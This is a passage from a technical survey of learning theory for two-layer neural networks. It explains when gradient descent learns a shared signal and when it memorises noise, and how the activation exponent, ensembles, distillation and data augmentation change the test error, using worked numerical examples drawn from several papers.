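Gradient descent takes discrete steps and gᵢ isn't exactly constant, so a proof can't rely on the solution above. Allen-Zhu and Li recover it for discrete steps by dividing the growth from x₀ to 1 into stretches in which x increases by a factor of 1 + δ, with δ small. Within a stretch, x^(q−1) is nearly constant, which gives upper and lower bounds on the number of steps. Adding up the stretches gives a geometric series, and for small δ its sum is again 1/((q−2)·a·x₀^(q−2)).

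Allen-Zhu and Li compare two sequences that grow by the same rule at different rates. Suppose the second sequence's rate is S times the first's, but the first starts at slightly more than S^(1/(q−2)) times the second's starting value. Then, when the first reaches constant size, the second is still within a logarithmic factor of where it began. Inserting the rates and starting values of signal and noise into this condition again gives n·SNR^q ≥ 1. But Allen-Zhu and Li assume that S is a constant, whereas here it depends on n and the SNR, so their lemma supports the scaling but doesn't prove it. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) uses similar comparison lemmas for convolutional networks.

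Cao and colleagues use a cruder argument that avoids this assumption. When the signal is faster, they bound its growth time from above by replacing x^(q−1) with x₀^(q−2)·x, which makes the growth exponential at the initial rate. For q = 3 and growth from 0.005 to 3, this overestimates the time by a factor of about 6. For the noise, they suppose that all coefficients stay below half the typical starting response. One step can then add at most a small fixed amount, so the coefficients do stay below that level for a number of steps that can be calculated. The condition on n·SNR^q ensures that the signal reaches constant size well within that number.

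When the noise grows faster, signal and noise swap roles in the proof. But the network then has to memorise every training example, so for each example the proof needs a neuron with a large enough starting response to it. With enough neurons, this holds for all n examples at once with high probability.

### Stage two: why the trailing coefficient stays small

Once a response reaches constant size, the network begins to fit the data and the gᵢ fall. This slows signal and noise alike, so it doesn't help the smaller response catch up. At an SNR of 0.5, the signal response is 1 and the noise response is 0.0109 when stage two begins. With the rates used for the table, the signal response then grows about 200,000 times as fast as the noise response, so while the signal response rises from 1 to 2, the noise response rises by less than 0.00001.

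The signal doesn't have to grow much further to fit the data. Suppose m = 10 and a single neuron produces almost the entire output for its class. A response of x then gives an output of x³/10. A loss of 0.001 requires an output of 6.9, so the response only has to reach 4.1. The leading coefficient fits the data while the trailing one is still on the flat part of the activation, so the trailing one stops growing.

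But the logistic loss never reaches zero, so tiny pushes continue as long as training does. The proof has to show that they don't add up to something large. Cao and colleagues do this by bounding the total loss over all steps of stage two. For the case in which the signal leads, they define a reference network W* by adding 2qm·log(2q/ε)·aᵣμ/‖μ‖² to each neuron's starting vector, where ε is the training loss they want to reach. The argument then has four steps:

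1. Multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^q. It follows that the inner product of the weights with the gradient of f is exactly q·f.
2. At least one neuron on each side already responds strongly to the signal. This makes the inner product of W* with the gradient of yᵢf(xᵢ) at least q·log(2q/ε) for every training example.
3. Because the logistic loss is convex, these two facts together imply that a step reduces the squared distance between the weights and W* by at least η[(2q−1)L − ε], where L is the current training loss.
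4. A squared distance can't become negative. Adding up all steps therefore limits the sum of the losses to about m³/(η‖μ‖²), apart from logarithms.

Since the sum is bounded, the average loss falls as training continues, and the loss must drop below ε at some step. The factor gᵢ is never larger than the loss of example i, so the sum of all future gᵢ is also bounded. Multiplying this sum by the small slope at the noise response bounds the noise coefficients' growth in stage two by m²·SNR^(−2)·x^(q−1), where x is about their size at the end of stage one. For small enough starting weights, this growth is less than x, so the coefficients at most double.

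The proof is nearly identical when the noise leads. The reference network contains the training noise vectors in place of μ, and the upper bound on the summed loss becomes nm³/(ησ_p²d). With this bound, the signal coefficients at most double.

### The two theorems and the gap between them

Cao and colleagues state the results as two theorems. Both hold with probability at least 1 − 1/d when the steps and starting weights are small enough and the dimension d is much larger than the number of examples. The table omits constants and logarithms from the conditions and the numbers of steps.

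| | Signal learned | Noise memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | n·SNR^q ≥ 1 | n·SNR^q ≤ 1 |
| Signal coefficients | At least one per class reaches constant size | All stay of order σ₀‖μ‖ |
| Noise coefficients | All stay of order σ₀σ_p√d | At least one per training example reaches constant size |
| Training loss | At most ε | At most ε |
| Test loss | At most 6ε + e^(−n²) | At least 0.1 |
| Steps in stage one | m/(ησ₀^(q−2)‖μ‖^q) | nm/(ησ₀^(q−2)(σ_p√d)^q) |
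| Steps in stage two | m³/(ηε‖μ‖²) | nm³/(ηεσ_p²d) |

When the network memorises the noise, the lower bound on the test loss holds at every training step, so stopping early can't bring the loss below it.

Neither theorem covers the band between the two conditions. Cao and colleagues draw it as a slim strip and describe the transition as sharp. This is a fair description of the scaling, because the two conditions differ only by constants and logarithms, which matter less as n and the SNR vary over many orders of magnitude. But for a problem of moderate size, the band is very wide.

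Its width follows from the constants in the proofs. With q = 3, n = 100, m = 10, a starting noise response of 0.01, a failure probability of 1% and the one unspecified constant set to 1, the proof of signal learning requires n·SNR³ to be at least about 760,000, or an SNR near 20. The proof of memorisation requires it to be at most about 1/6,900, or an SNR near 0.011. The SNR of 0.215 and all the rows of the earlier table lie between these limits. Most of the width comes from the method of proof, which assumes a pessimistic growth rate for the leading response and the most favourable starting value among all neurons for the trailing one, and requires the two times to differ by a further factor of two. So the theorems establish how the boundary moves with n and the SNR, and the simple equation roughly locates it.

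In an actual network near the boundary, the random starting weights probably have a large effect on what is learned first. The noise responses of different examples start at different values, and some may grow large before the signal response does. The network could then memorise part of the training set and learn the signal from the rest, which neither theorem describes.

### What the initialisation still affects

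The scale σ₀ cancels from the ratio of the escape times, but the theorems bound it above and below. The upper bound comes mainly from stage two, where the trailing coefficient may at most double. When the signal leads, this requires m²·n^(2/q)·x^(q−2) to be below 1, where x is the trailing noise response. For q = 3, m = 10 and n = 100, the starting noise response must be below about 0.0005, even ignoring logarithmic factors. The worked example uses 0.01, which is about 20 times too large for the proof, although the stage-one equation gives the same ratio of times for both values.

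The lower limit comes from the overlaps between noise vectors. As the network memorises other examples, their noise vectors also raise or lower its response to ξᵢ. A decrease larger than the starting response could switch the relevant neuron off before the network had memorised example i. The random start must therefore be larger than the total overlap. A higher dimension makes the overlaps smaller, which widens the range between the two limits.

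### How far the condition carries over

The power q in the condition reflects the shape of the activation near zero, where the responses spend almost all of stage one. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* confirms this with an activation that equals z^q/(qκ^(q−1)) for inputs between 0 and a small threshold κ and continues as a straight line of slope 1 above it. For ordinary gradient descent, stage one ends when the noise responses reach κ. The time this takes is again proportional to n(σ_p√d)^(−q), and the network memorises the noise when 1/SNR exceeds n^(1/q) up to logarithms, the same condition as before. The linear part does not change this condition because the signal response never reaches it. The argument needs changes for q = 2 or the ordinary ReLU, because growth from a small start takes a different form.

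The two-stage proof also works when the training rule changes. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) applies it to training that adds random noise to every gradient step to protect privacy. The condition for memorisation is the same, and the accumulated privacy noise adds an extra term to the quantities the proof tracks.

The theorem on memorisation bounds the test loss but not the test error. A network with y·f(x) = 0.1 on every new example would have a test loss of 0.64 and still make no mistakes. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* also bounds the test error, for the activation it studies. If the starting weights satisfy a further upper limit, of order 1/(m‖μ‖√d), the test error is at least 11% from shortly after the end of stage one until the end of training.

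## From the trained weights to the test error, and how the activation function changes it

How the solutions of the growth equation x′ = a·x^(q−1) behave depends on the activation exponent q. When q is above 2, growth is explosive and the trailing coefficient stays near its starting size. When q = 2, the equation becomes x′ = a·x and growth is exponential. When q = 1, as in the ordinary ReLU, the right-hand side is the constant a, so an active neuron's response grows linearly whatever its starting size. The exponent therefore determines how much signal a network picks up while it is memorising noise, which affects the test error.

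### The squared ReLU: exponential growth

With q = 2, the growth rate is η‖μ‖²/(2m) for the signal and ησ_p²d/(nm) for the noise. The signal rate is n·SNR²/2 times the noise rate, so the boundary lies at an SNR of order 1/√n. For 100 examples, the boundary is 0.1 without the factor of 1/2 and 0.14 with it. The corresponding values for q = 3 are 0.215 and 0.27. The running example has an SNR of 0.2, so the squared activation favours the signal, while the cubic one slightly favours the noise if we ignore constants.

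The trailing coefficient now grows too. The signal response starts at 0.002 and must grow 500-fold to reach 1. The noise response grows at half the rate, so in the same time it grows by a factor of √500, about 22, from 0.01 to 0.22. If the starting weights were 100 times smaller, the noise response would be only 0.022 when the signal response reached 1. A clean separation between signal and noise therefore depends on a small initialisation.

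Huang and colleagues prove the result for the noise side of this boundary. If the SNR is below 1/√n by a logarithmic factor, plain gradient descent makes the training loss as small as desired, but the test error is at least 24%. They chose the squared ReLU because their second layer is fixed, and they expect squaring the ReLU to mimic training both layers of an ordinary ReLU network.

In one of their simulations, 200 examples in 2,000 dimensions had a signal of length 2 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, so n·SNR²/2 was 0.8, just on the noise side of the threshold. The training loss fell almost to zero, but the noise coefficients ended far above the signal coefficients and test accuracy was poor. They then varied the SNR from 0.03 to 0.10 and the number of examples from 100 to 700. Plain gradient descent failed where the SNR was of order 1/√n or lower, as predicted from the growth rates.

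### The ordinary ReLU: growth at a fixed ratio

The slope of a ReLU is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. A strong response therefore doesn't speed up learning, and the update rules reduce to sums over the active examples. If all the factors gᵢ are equal and half of the examples activate a neuron through their signal patch, then

γ = (n·SNR²/2)·ρᵢ

for every example i that the neuron memorises, at every step. The factor of 1/2 matters little, so the signal coefficient is roughly n·SNR² times a noise coefficient. Neither coefficient can shut the other out. A lower SNR makes the signal's share smaller, but the share doesn't collapse at any particular value.

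With ReLU, every neuron also ends up learning the signal. With q above 2, if a neuron counts for cups but starts with a negative ⟨w, μ⟩, that inner product gets stuck near zero. With ReLU, it keeps rising at full speed and crosses zero. The neuron is then active on the cups, which keep pushing it up.

Kou and colleagues prove the fixed ratio without assuming equal gᵢ. In their result, each neuron's signal coefficient stays within constant factors of SNR² times the sum of its positive noise coefficients. The proof rests on two facts:

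- Once the noise patch of an example from a neuron's own class activates the neuron, it keeps doing so for the rest of training. At the start, at least an eighth of all examples are of this kind for each neuron, and their number never falls.
- The factors gᵢ of any two examples differ by at most a constant factor, so no single example dominates the sum.

### How a trained network responds to a new example

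The coefficients describe the response to training examples. A new example contains the same signal but a fresh noise vector ξ, which overlaps with the memorised ones only by chance. The memorised part of a neuron's weights responds to it with

Σᵢ ρᵢ ⟨ξᵢ, ξ⟩/‖ξᵢ‖².

Each inner product has size σ_p²√d and a random sign, and each squared length is about σ_p²d. If the coefficients all have size ρ, each term therefore has size ρ/√d. The signs are independent, so n terms add up to about ρ√(n/d). The signal response is γ, or about n·SNR²·ρ. Dividing the signal response by the noise response and squaring gives

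(n·SNR²)² · d/n = n·d·SNR⁴ = n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d).

The signal usually determines the network's prediction on a new example when this quantity is well above 1, and chance overlaps usually determine it when the quantity is well below 1.

With n = 100, d = 10,000, σ_p = 1 and a signal of length 5, the SNR is 0.05. Then n·SNR² is 0.25, so the noise coefficients are about four times the signal coefficient, and the network fits its training data mostly by memorising. But on a new example, the noise response shrinks from ρ to about 0.1ρ, while the signal response is still 0.25ρ. The signal is therefore 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, which is the square root of n·d·SNR⁴ = 6.25. Noise with the wrong sign outweighs a signal of that size in about one example in 160.

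The constants left out of this calculation halve both responses, so they don't change the ratio. They arise because only about half of the examples drive a neuron's signal coefficient, and the neuron memorises only about a quarter of all the examples. The whole network's error is probably lower than one in 160, because the network averages over many neurons. The example is on the benign side, despite heavy memorisation.

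The squared ReLU gives a different outcome on the same data. If the starting weights again have standard deviation 0.0001, the noise response grows 100-fold, from 0.01 to 1, while the signal response only rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0009. If a neuron has memorised a single example with coefficient 1, its response to fresh noise already has size 1/√d = 0.01, over ten times the signal response.

The table sets each boundary quantity equal to 1 for n = 100 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first two rows are about which coefficient grows first, and the third compares responses on a new example.

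| Activation | Growth from a small start | Trailing coefficient | Boundary quantity | SNR at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 3 | Explosive | Stays near its starting size | n·SNR³ | 0.215 |
| q = 2 | Exponential | Grows by a smaller power | n·SNR² | 0.1 |
| q = 1 (ReLU) | Linear | Keeps a fixed share | n·d·SNR⁴ | 0.032 |

A ReLU network can therefore memorise heavily and still classify new examples well when the SNR is between (nd)^(−1/4) and n^(−1/2), here between 0.032 and 0.1. This range exists whenever d is larger than n, and it widens as d grows, because noise vectors overlap less by chance in higher dimensions. But if the signal length and σ_p stay fixed, increasing d also lowers the SNR, which makes the task harder.

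### The theorem for ReLU networks

Kou and colleagues turn this estimate into a theorem for data in which each label is flipped with probability p, so the best possible test error is p. Under conditions on the dimension, the signal and the initialisation, gradient descent reaches training loss ε within about mn/(ηεσ_p²d) steps, up to logarithms, and two bounds hold with high probability:

- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ_p⁴d)).
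- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ do not depend on any of the other quantities. Both bounds still hold if training continues for any further number of steps polynomial in the problem's parameters.

One of the theorem's conditions is that the dimension d exceeds a large multiple of n‖μ‖²/σ_p², which is equivalent to n·SNR² being small. The theorem therefore applies only where the noise coefficients are larger than the signal coefficients, so every case of benign overfitting it covers involves heavy memorisation. Flipped labels make some memorisation unavoidable. A cup labelled as a shoe still contains the cup signal, so the network can fit the wrong label only if its response to that example's noise outweighs its response to the signal.

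The theorem guarantees little for a problem of moderate size. In the example with an SNR of 0.05, d equals n², but the theorem requires d to exceed n² by a constant factor and several logarithmic factors. Even setting that aside, the bound on the excess error is exp(−6.25/C₂), which is 0.2% if C₂ is 1 but 54%, worse than guessing, if C₂ is 10. The lower bound also requires a flip rate below 1/22 (about 4.5%).

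The simulations suggest that the threshold also holds outside the theorem's conditions. Kou and colleagues trained networks with 10 neurons per class on 20 examples with 10% of the labels flipped, varying the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the signal length from 1 to 11. At d = 100 and a signal length of 5, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) is 125, and the test error fell to the optimal 10% while the training loss went to zero. This case violates the theorem's conditions on both the dimension and the flip rate.

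### What had to change in the proof

For q above 2, Cao and colleagues only needed to track the neuron with the largest coefficient, because it outgrows the rest. Active ReLU neurons all learn at the same speed, so Kou and colleagues had to bound every neuron's coefficients, which the fixed ratio makes possible.

Flipped labels cause a second difficulty, because the signal coefficient keeps growing only if the factors gᵢ stay balanced. The proof that they do relies on differences between examples correcting themselves. The value yᵢf(xᵢ), which determines an example's loss, is close to the average of its noise coefficients over the neurons of its class. If this value is larger for one example than for another, the first example has a smaller gᵢ, so its noise coefficients grow more slowly until the other catches up. In a simulation, the largest and smallest values of yᵢf(xᵢ) never differed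 by more than 6.

The proof that the training loss converges also changes. It still uses the distance to a reference network, but that network is now formed by adding only noise vectors to the starting weights. The proof shows that memorisation alone can fit the training data, even when the trained network classifies new examples well.

Standard generalisation bounds show that training and test error are close, which can't be true here because the training error is zero and the test error is at least p. Kou and colleagues instead calculate the chance of a mistake from the trained weights. If the network's prediction differs from the true class with probability P, the test error is p + (1 − 2p)P, so they only need to bound P from above and below.

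The upper bound limits how often the network misclassifies a new cup. The shoe neurons are inactive on the cup's signal patch, so they can cause a mistake only through its noise patch. Their total response to random noise has a mean and a spread proportional to the lengths of their weight vectors. These lengths are about ρ√n/(σ_p√d), which gives the ratio calculated above. The probability that a Gaussian quantity exceeds its typical size by a given factor falls exponentially in the square of that factor, which gives the exponential term in the theorem.

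The lower bound takes more work, since the responses of the cup and shoe neurons to noise might cancel. The proof constructs a short vector v from the sum of the training noise vectors of one class. Below the threshold, v can be shorter than 0.06σ_p and still have a large effect on the output, because the neurons of that class have memorised all the vectors in the sum. The argument then runs as follows:

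1. For any noise vector ξ, replacing ξ by ξ + v and −ξ by −ξ + v changes the noise part of the output by more, in total, than four times what is needed to override the signal.
2. At least one of the four vectors ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v must therefore produce a noise output large enough to override the signal.
3. Shifting Gaussian noise by such a short v changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03. Since ξ and −ξ are equally likely, a random noise vector is large enough with probability at least 0.22.
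4. The noise is independent of the class, so it points towards the wrong class at least half of the time, and P is at least 0.11.

### The same threshold without patches

Frei and colleagues found the same quantity earlier for a smoothed leaky ReLU network on inputs without patches, x = yμ + ξ. When the noise has standard deviation about 1, the test error is at most p + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)), where p is the label-flip rate and C is a constant.

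A much simpler rule helps explain the agreement. It adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and classifies a new input by the sign of its inner product with the sum. The signal contributes n‖μ‖² to this inner product, and chance overlaps with the training noise contribute about σ_p²√(nd). With n = 100, d = 10,000, σ_p = 1 and a signal of length 5, these are 2,500 and 1,000, again a ratio of 2.5. Squaring the general ratio gives n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d). In high dimensions, the training examples are nearly orthogonal and their losses fall at similar rates, so training gives them similar weight and the network behaves much like this rule.

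Their proof divides the average output on correctly labelled new examples by the length of the network's weights, and shows that this ratio is at least of order ‖μ‖²√(n/d). The argument requires an activation that is smooth and has a positive slope, so Kou and colleagues could not reuse it for the ReLU. The argument also gives a slower guarantee, with order 1/ε² steps instead of 1/ε.

The theorem has no matching lower bound for the network, but Frei and colleagues cite a lower bound by Giraud and Verzelen for Gaussian clusters without label flips. On this data, no learning method can achieve an error below c·exp(−c′·min(‖μ‖², n‖μ‖⁴/d)), where c and c′ are constants. A network below the threshold therefore fails here because the examples contain too little information.

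That explanation doesn't apply to data with patches, where each example contains an exact copy of μ or −μ. A method that looked for a repeated patch could find it from two examples, so the threshold of Kou and colleagues is a limit of gradient descent on this network rather than of the data.

### XOR labels, where no linear rule works

Meng and colleagues tested whether the threshold, which a simple sum shares, depends on the task being linear. They used the XOR data model, in which one class has the signals u and −u, the other has v and −v, and no linear rule beats chance. The ReLU network has the same threshold on this task. Its test error is at most p + exp(−C₂n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d)) above the threshold and exceeds p by a constant below it.

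The network does this by using different neurons for different signals. Suppose a neuron contributes to the output for the class with signals ±u. If its initial response to u is positive, only examples with +u activate it through the signal patch, and they push its weights further towards u. If the response is negative, the same happens with −u. Because the initialization is random, roughly half of these neurons learn each signal. Examples with ±v push the neuron's response to v back towards zero, whether it is positive or negative, so it stays near its initial size. Each signal appears in only a quarter of the examples, but this changes the threshold only by a constant.

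This division is harder to prove when u and v are not orthogonal, because a push along v then also moves the neuron along u, by the size of the push multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Meng and colleagues show that the factors gᵢ of two examples differ by at most a factor of about 2, so the unwanted pushes are at most about twice the cosine times the wanted ones. They are certain to be smaller than the wanted ones only if the cosine is below about 0.5.

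For larger cosines, the proof replaces each gᵢ with a close approximation that depends only on the length of the example's noise vector and the number of neurons the example activates at the start. The approximations for different examples are independent, so the ratio between their sums over two large groups is predictable. The unwanted pushes then amount to roughly the cosine times the wanted ones, so the wanted pushes are stronger as long as the cosine is below 1 by at least order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

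The second theorem is looser. Up to logarithmic factors, it guarantees benign overfitting when ‖μ‖⁴(1 − cos θ)² is at least m²σ_p⁴d and harmful overfitting when ‖μ‖⁴ is at most mσ_p⁴d, where θ is the angle between u and v. For m = 40 and cos θ = 0.8, the two thresholds for ‖μ‖⁴ differ by a factor of 1,000. Neither condition includes the number of examples, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the larger initialisation in this proof.

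Their simulations used exactly these values of m and the cosine, and the results followed the simpler threshold. With d = 200, they varied n from 4 to 598 and plotted test accuracy against n and σ_p⁴d/‖μ‖⁴. The lines of equal accuracy were straight, as expected if accuracy depends on n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d). The gap in the second theorem therefore probably comes from the method of proof.

Meng and colleagues also informally compare their network with kernel methods, which use fixed features. When the signal length and σ_p are both constants, their formula suggests that the network needs more than order d examples, whereas kernel methods need more than order d² on a related XOR task. But their theorem requires d to be at least of order n², so it doesn't cover cases with more examples than dimensions.

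On data without patches, test error can also depend on when training stops. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023) proves that a ReLU network trained on XOR clusters with flipped labels first overfits catastrophically, with test error close to chance, and overfits benignly only later in training.

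## Data with several true features, rare examples or informative noise

In the two-patch model, all examples of a class share one signal and no noise vector occurs twice, so memorising noise never helps on a new example. Real classes are more varied. A car photographed from the front shows headlights but hardly any wheel, only a few of the cows in a photo collection may face left, and an untidy handwritten 7 may resemble other untidy 7s. Theorists have added each kind of variety to the data model, and each addition changes which examples a network memorises or how memorising them affects the test error.

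### Two signals per class and a random choice between them

Allen-Zhu and Li explain their multi-view model with an example that has two classes, each with two signals, such as wheels and headlights for cars. In each class, 80% of the images show both signals, 10% only the first and 10% only the second. Every image also contains a weak trace of one of the other class's signals, just as a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye. A network that learned all four signals would make no mistakes, but a network trained by gradient descent usually learns only one per class.

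The random start decides which one. Both signals of a class take part in the growth-rate race, and the escape time of each depends on its growth rate and its starting response. Let x₁ and x₂ be the largest starting responses to wheels and headlights among the neurons that count for cars, and let S₁ and S₂ measure how strongly the two signals appear in the training images that contain both. Wheels win if

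x₁ > x₂ · (S₂/S₁)^(1/(q−2)),

and the proof asks for a slightly larger lead. With q = 4, the value that Allen-Zhu and Li use, headlights could push the weights twice as hard and wheels would still win if x₁ were more than 1.41 times x₂. The starting weights are random, so either signal can win, although the stronger one wins more often.

Suppose the network learns wheels first. It then correctly classifies the 90% of cars that have wheels, with or without headlights. The factors gᵢ for these cars fall towards zero, so the cars stop contributing to the gradient, even though most of them also contain headlights. Only the 10% without wheels still push the weights towards headlights, and the network's response to headlights is still close to its small starting value, where the activation is almost flat.

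The network memorises these remaining examples before it can learn headlights from them, partly because there are so few of them in the theorem's setting. With k classes, about k^1.2 training examples in total show only one signal. For k = 100 that is roughly 250 examples. Of these, between one and two per class on average lack the signal the network has learned.

The noise also has a head start because, in the data model, a car without clear wheels still contains a faint trace of them. The trace has a relative strength of k^(−0.2) in one of the paper's sample settings, or 0.4 for k = 100. The wheel neurons already respond strongly to wheels, so the trace partly activates them. With q = 4 the slope grows with the cube of the response, so it is proportional to 0.063 at the trace and to 0.001 at a typical starting response of 0.1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a single example therefore pushes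 the network about 60 times as strongly towards the noise around the trace as towards headlights, and the wheel neurons memorise the example through that noise.

In the small example, the network ends with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy. The theorem applies when there are many classes. A single network then fits all training examples, and its test error lies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, where μ is the share of examples with only one clear signal. The network misclassifies nearly every new example that contains only a faint trace of the signal learned for its class, because traces of other classes' signals outweigh it. The range is narrow because each class has its own random draw, and the draws average out over many classes. This agrees with the experiments on CIFAR-100, where the accuracy of ten networks with different random starts had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage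 points.

### Why averaging and distillation recover the missing signals

Which signal a network learns depends on its random initial weights. If each network is equally likely to learn wheels or headlights, the chance that ten networks all miss headlights is 1 in 1,024. On a car image without wheels, the networks that learned headlights give a large output for "car" and the others give small outputs for every class, so averaging the outputs gives the correct class. The theorem bounds the ensemble's error by 0.001μ, and the number of networks required grows only as a power of log k.

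In knowledge distillation, a new network learns to match the outputs of an existing model as well as the labels. These outputs contain information that the labels lack. When an image of a car contains a trace of a cat signal, an ensemble that has learned both cat signals gives outputs in the ratio 2 to 0.1 for car and cat. A single network that has learned only the other cat signal gives 2 to 0. This network already fits the label, so training on the label alone would not teach it the missing signal, but it must learn that signal to match the 0.1. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a network distilled from the ensemble also has an error of at most 0.001μ.

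Self-distillation trains a student network to match a single teacher network of the same kind. The student learns the teacher's signals as well as those its own random start favours. Each set contains about half of all signals, so together they contain about three quarters, and the bound on the error falls to 0.26μ. If 20% of the examples showed only one signal (μ = 0.2), the error would be about 10% for a single network, at most 5.2% after self-distillation and at most 0.02% for the ensemble.

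The table gives test accuracies from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on real images. The ResNets are standard image networks. The last row is for a network in the lazy regime, and its entry in the first column is the best of ten runs instead of the mean.

| Network and data | One network | Average of ten | Ten trained as one large network | Distilled from the ten | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
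| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-28-2, CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 95.0% | 93.1% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Lazy ResNet-10-2, CIFAR-10 | 69.2% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 66.1% |

Training the ten ordinary ResNets jointly gives lower accuracy than training a single network, so size alone does not explain why an ensemble of separately trained networks helps. This fits the theory, because once some part of the large network has learned wheels, the gradient that would make the other parts learn headlights disappears. In the lazy regime, joint training works at least as well as separate training, because each network has its own fixed random features and joint training can weight them better. The lazy network gains nothing from distillation, since it cannot acquire features that it did not start with.

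Distilled networks also gain less from being ensembled. Ten ResNet-34s distilled from the ensemble had a mean accuracy of 73.6% on CIFAR-100, and their own ensemble reached 75.6%, below the original ensemble's 76.9%. The distilled networks had probably learned many of the same signals.

Allen-Zhu and Li found more direct evidence for several signals by experimenting on the inner layers of a network. They fed the output of an early block of a trained ResNet-28-2, which has 32 channels, into new networks that saw only four channels each. These networks reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.1% with all channels, so most images remain recognisable from a small part of the information. The accuracy of the ensemble fell less, from 80.3% to 78.8%, but its eight members together still saw every channel.

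Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) dispute this explanation in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*. They first confirmed that self-distillation also improves better-trained networks. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 77.7%, and from 78.2% to 80.7% with stronger data augmentation. They then repeated the procedure, using each student as the next teacher. If every round added the signals learned from another random initialization, accuracy should keep rising, with each gain about half the previous one. On CIFAR-10 without strong augmentation, accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.84% in the first round, then fell to 95.60% in the second and 95.59% in the third.

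The proposed explanation is instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where the weights can change slightly without raising the loss much. As evidence, a training method that directly seeks flat minima reached 96.25% without a teacher.

The drop after the first round counts against the multi-view account, but the evidence is mixed. With strong augmentation and more weight on the teacher's outputs, accuracy rose in every round, from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%. These changes are all a few tenths of a point or less, not much larger than the variation between runs. Ensembles on CIFAR-100 gain three to five points, and a theory could explain those gains well even if it is incomplete on repeated self-distillation.

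### Rare signals lose to noise

In the multi-view model, a network fails to learn a signal because it has already fitted most of the examples containing that signal by using another one. A network can also fail to learn a signal because few examples contain it. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) studies data in which each example contains exactly one of K signals, some common and some rare. In the paper's illustration, most cows in a set of pictures face right, and a network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise the others.

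The growth-rate argument needs only one change. If n_k of the n examples contain signal k, only those examples push the weights along it, so its growth rate is proportional to n_k/n. The growth rate of each noise vector is the same as before. The ratio of the escape times, ignoring constants, becomes

T_noise / T_k = n_k · SNR^q.

The network learns signal k if this quantity is well above 1. If the quantity is well below 1, the network fits the examples containing that signal by memorising their noise, and after that their gradients are too small for it to learn the signal. The trained weights are then roughly a sum of the common signals and the noise vectors of the examples with rare signals.

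With q = 3 and an SNR of 0.2, as in the running example, the network needs about 125 examples containing a signal to learn it, however large the training set is. Suppose that, of 1,000 pictures, 950 show cows facing right and 50 show cows facing left. The ratio is 7.6 for the right-facing cows, which the network learns, and 0.4 for the left-facing cows, which it memorises.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. If we add a mirror image of every picture, we have 2,000 pictures, with 1,000 cows facing each way, and the ratio rises to 8 for both. Each noise vector still receives only one push, provided that a mirrored background is nearly perpendicular to the original and so counts as a new noise vector. If the copies had the same noise as the originals, each noise vector would receive two pushes and the ratio would be 4, so augmentation would still help, but less.

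Shen and colleagues study data with one common signal and several rare ones, for q of at least 3. They prove that without augmentation, the network has learned none of the rare signals when it first fits every training example by a clear margin, and its test error is then at least about half the share of examples that contain them. They also prove that if augmentation makes all signals equally common, the test error is close to zero at the corresponding point in training.

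These results describe how quantities scale in very high dimensions. In the paper's sample setting, the number of examples is d^0.33 and the number of signals is d^0.06. For d = 10,000, that gives 21 examples and fewer than two signals. The theorem does not cover later training, although little learning seems likely once all the gradients are small.

A linear rule is much less likely than the network to miss a rare signal. Shen and colleagues consider the rule that adds up all training patches, each multiplied by its label. On a new example, signal k outweighs the chance overlaps with the training noise if n_k is larger than √(n/d)/SNR². For the cow pictures with d = 10,000, this threshold is about 8 examples, compared with 125 for the network. The linear rule gives every example the same weight, whereas in the network a small difference in growth rate determines what it learns. But the linear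 rule fails if the background contains many weak copies of the signals with the wrong sign. The network's activation suppresses these copies.

Shen and colleagues found that adding more data of the common kind can lower test accuracy. They trained a small convolutional network on inputs of 15 pixels, where the signal could appear at any pixel, and then added examples in which it always appeared at the third. Accuracy on balanced test data stayed the same or fell, unless the noise was very strong. This is surprising because convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, so they should transfer what they learn at one position to the others.

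Shen and colleagues also compared altered copies with new images, using training sets of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. A set of 25,000 different images plus one altered copy of each gave nearly the same test accuracy as 50,000 different images. One fixed copy per image is probably too little to teach the network that position does not matter in general. They suggest that a cat's ear shifted by two pixels instead acts almost like another example of a cat's ear. Augmentation can also weaken features that mislead the network on new data, if it scatters them over different positions.

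Augmentation also makes memorisation harder, since the network has to fit many versions of each example. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that deep networks trained with augmentation fitted completely random labels, but only the last layers memorised them, while the earlier layers still learned useful features. The proposed explanation is that the networks lacked the capacity to memorise every altered copy separately, so they had to use what the copies of an image have in common. A two-layer network with a fixed second layer trains only one layer, so it cannot split memorisation and feature learning between layers.

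### Why memorising rare examples can be necessary

In 2020, Vitaly Feldman argued that accurate learning can require memorisation, which so far in this report has been a sign that the network failed to learn something. In many real datasets, each class contains a few common types of example and a long tail of rare ones, some of which occur only once in the training set. A learner can't tell whether a single unusual example is an outlier or the only representative of a type that will come up again. If it ignores all such examples, it also ignores the useful ones.

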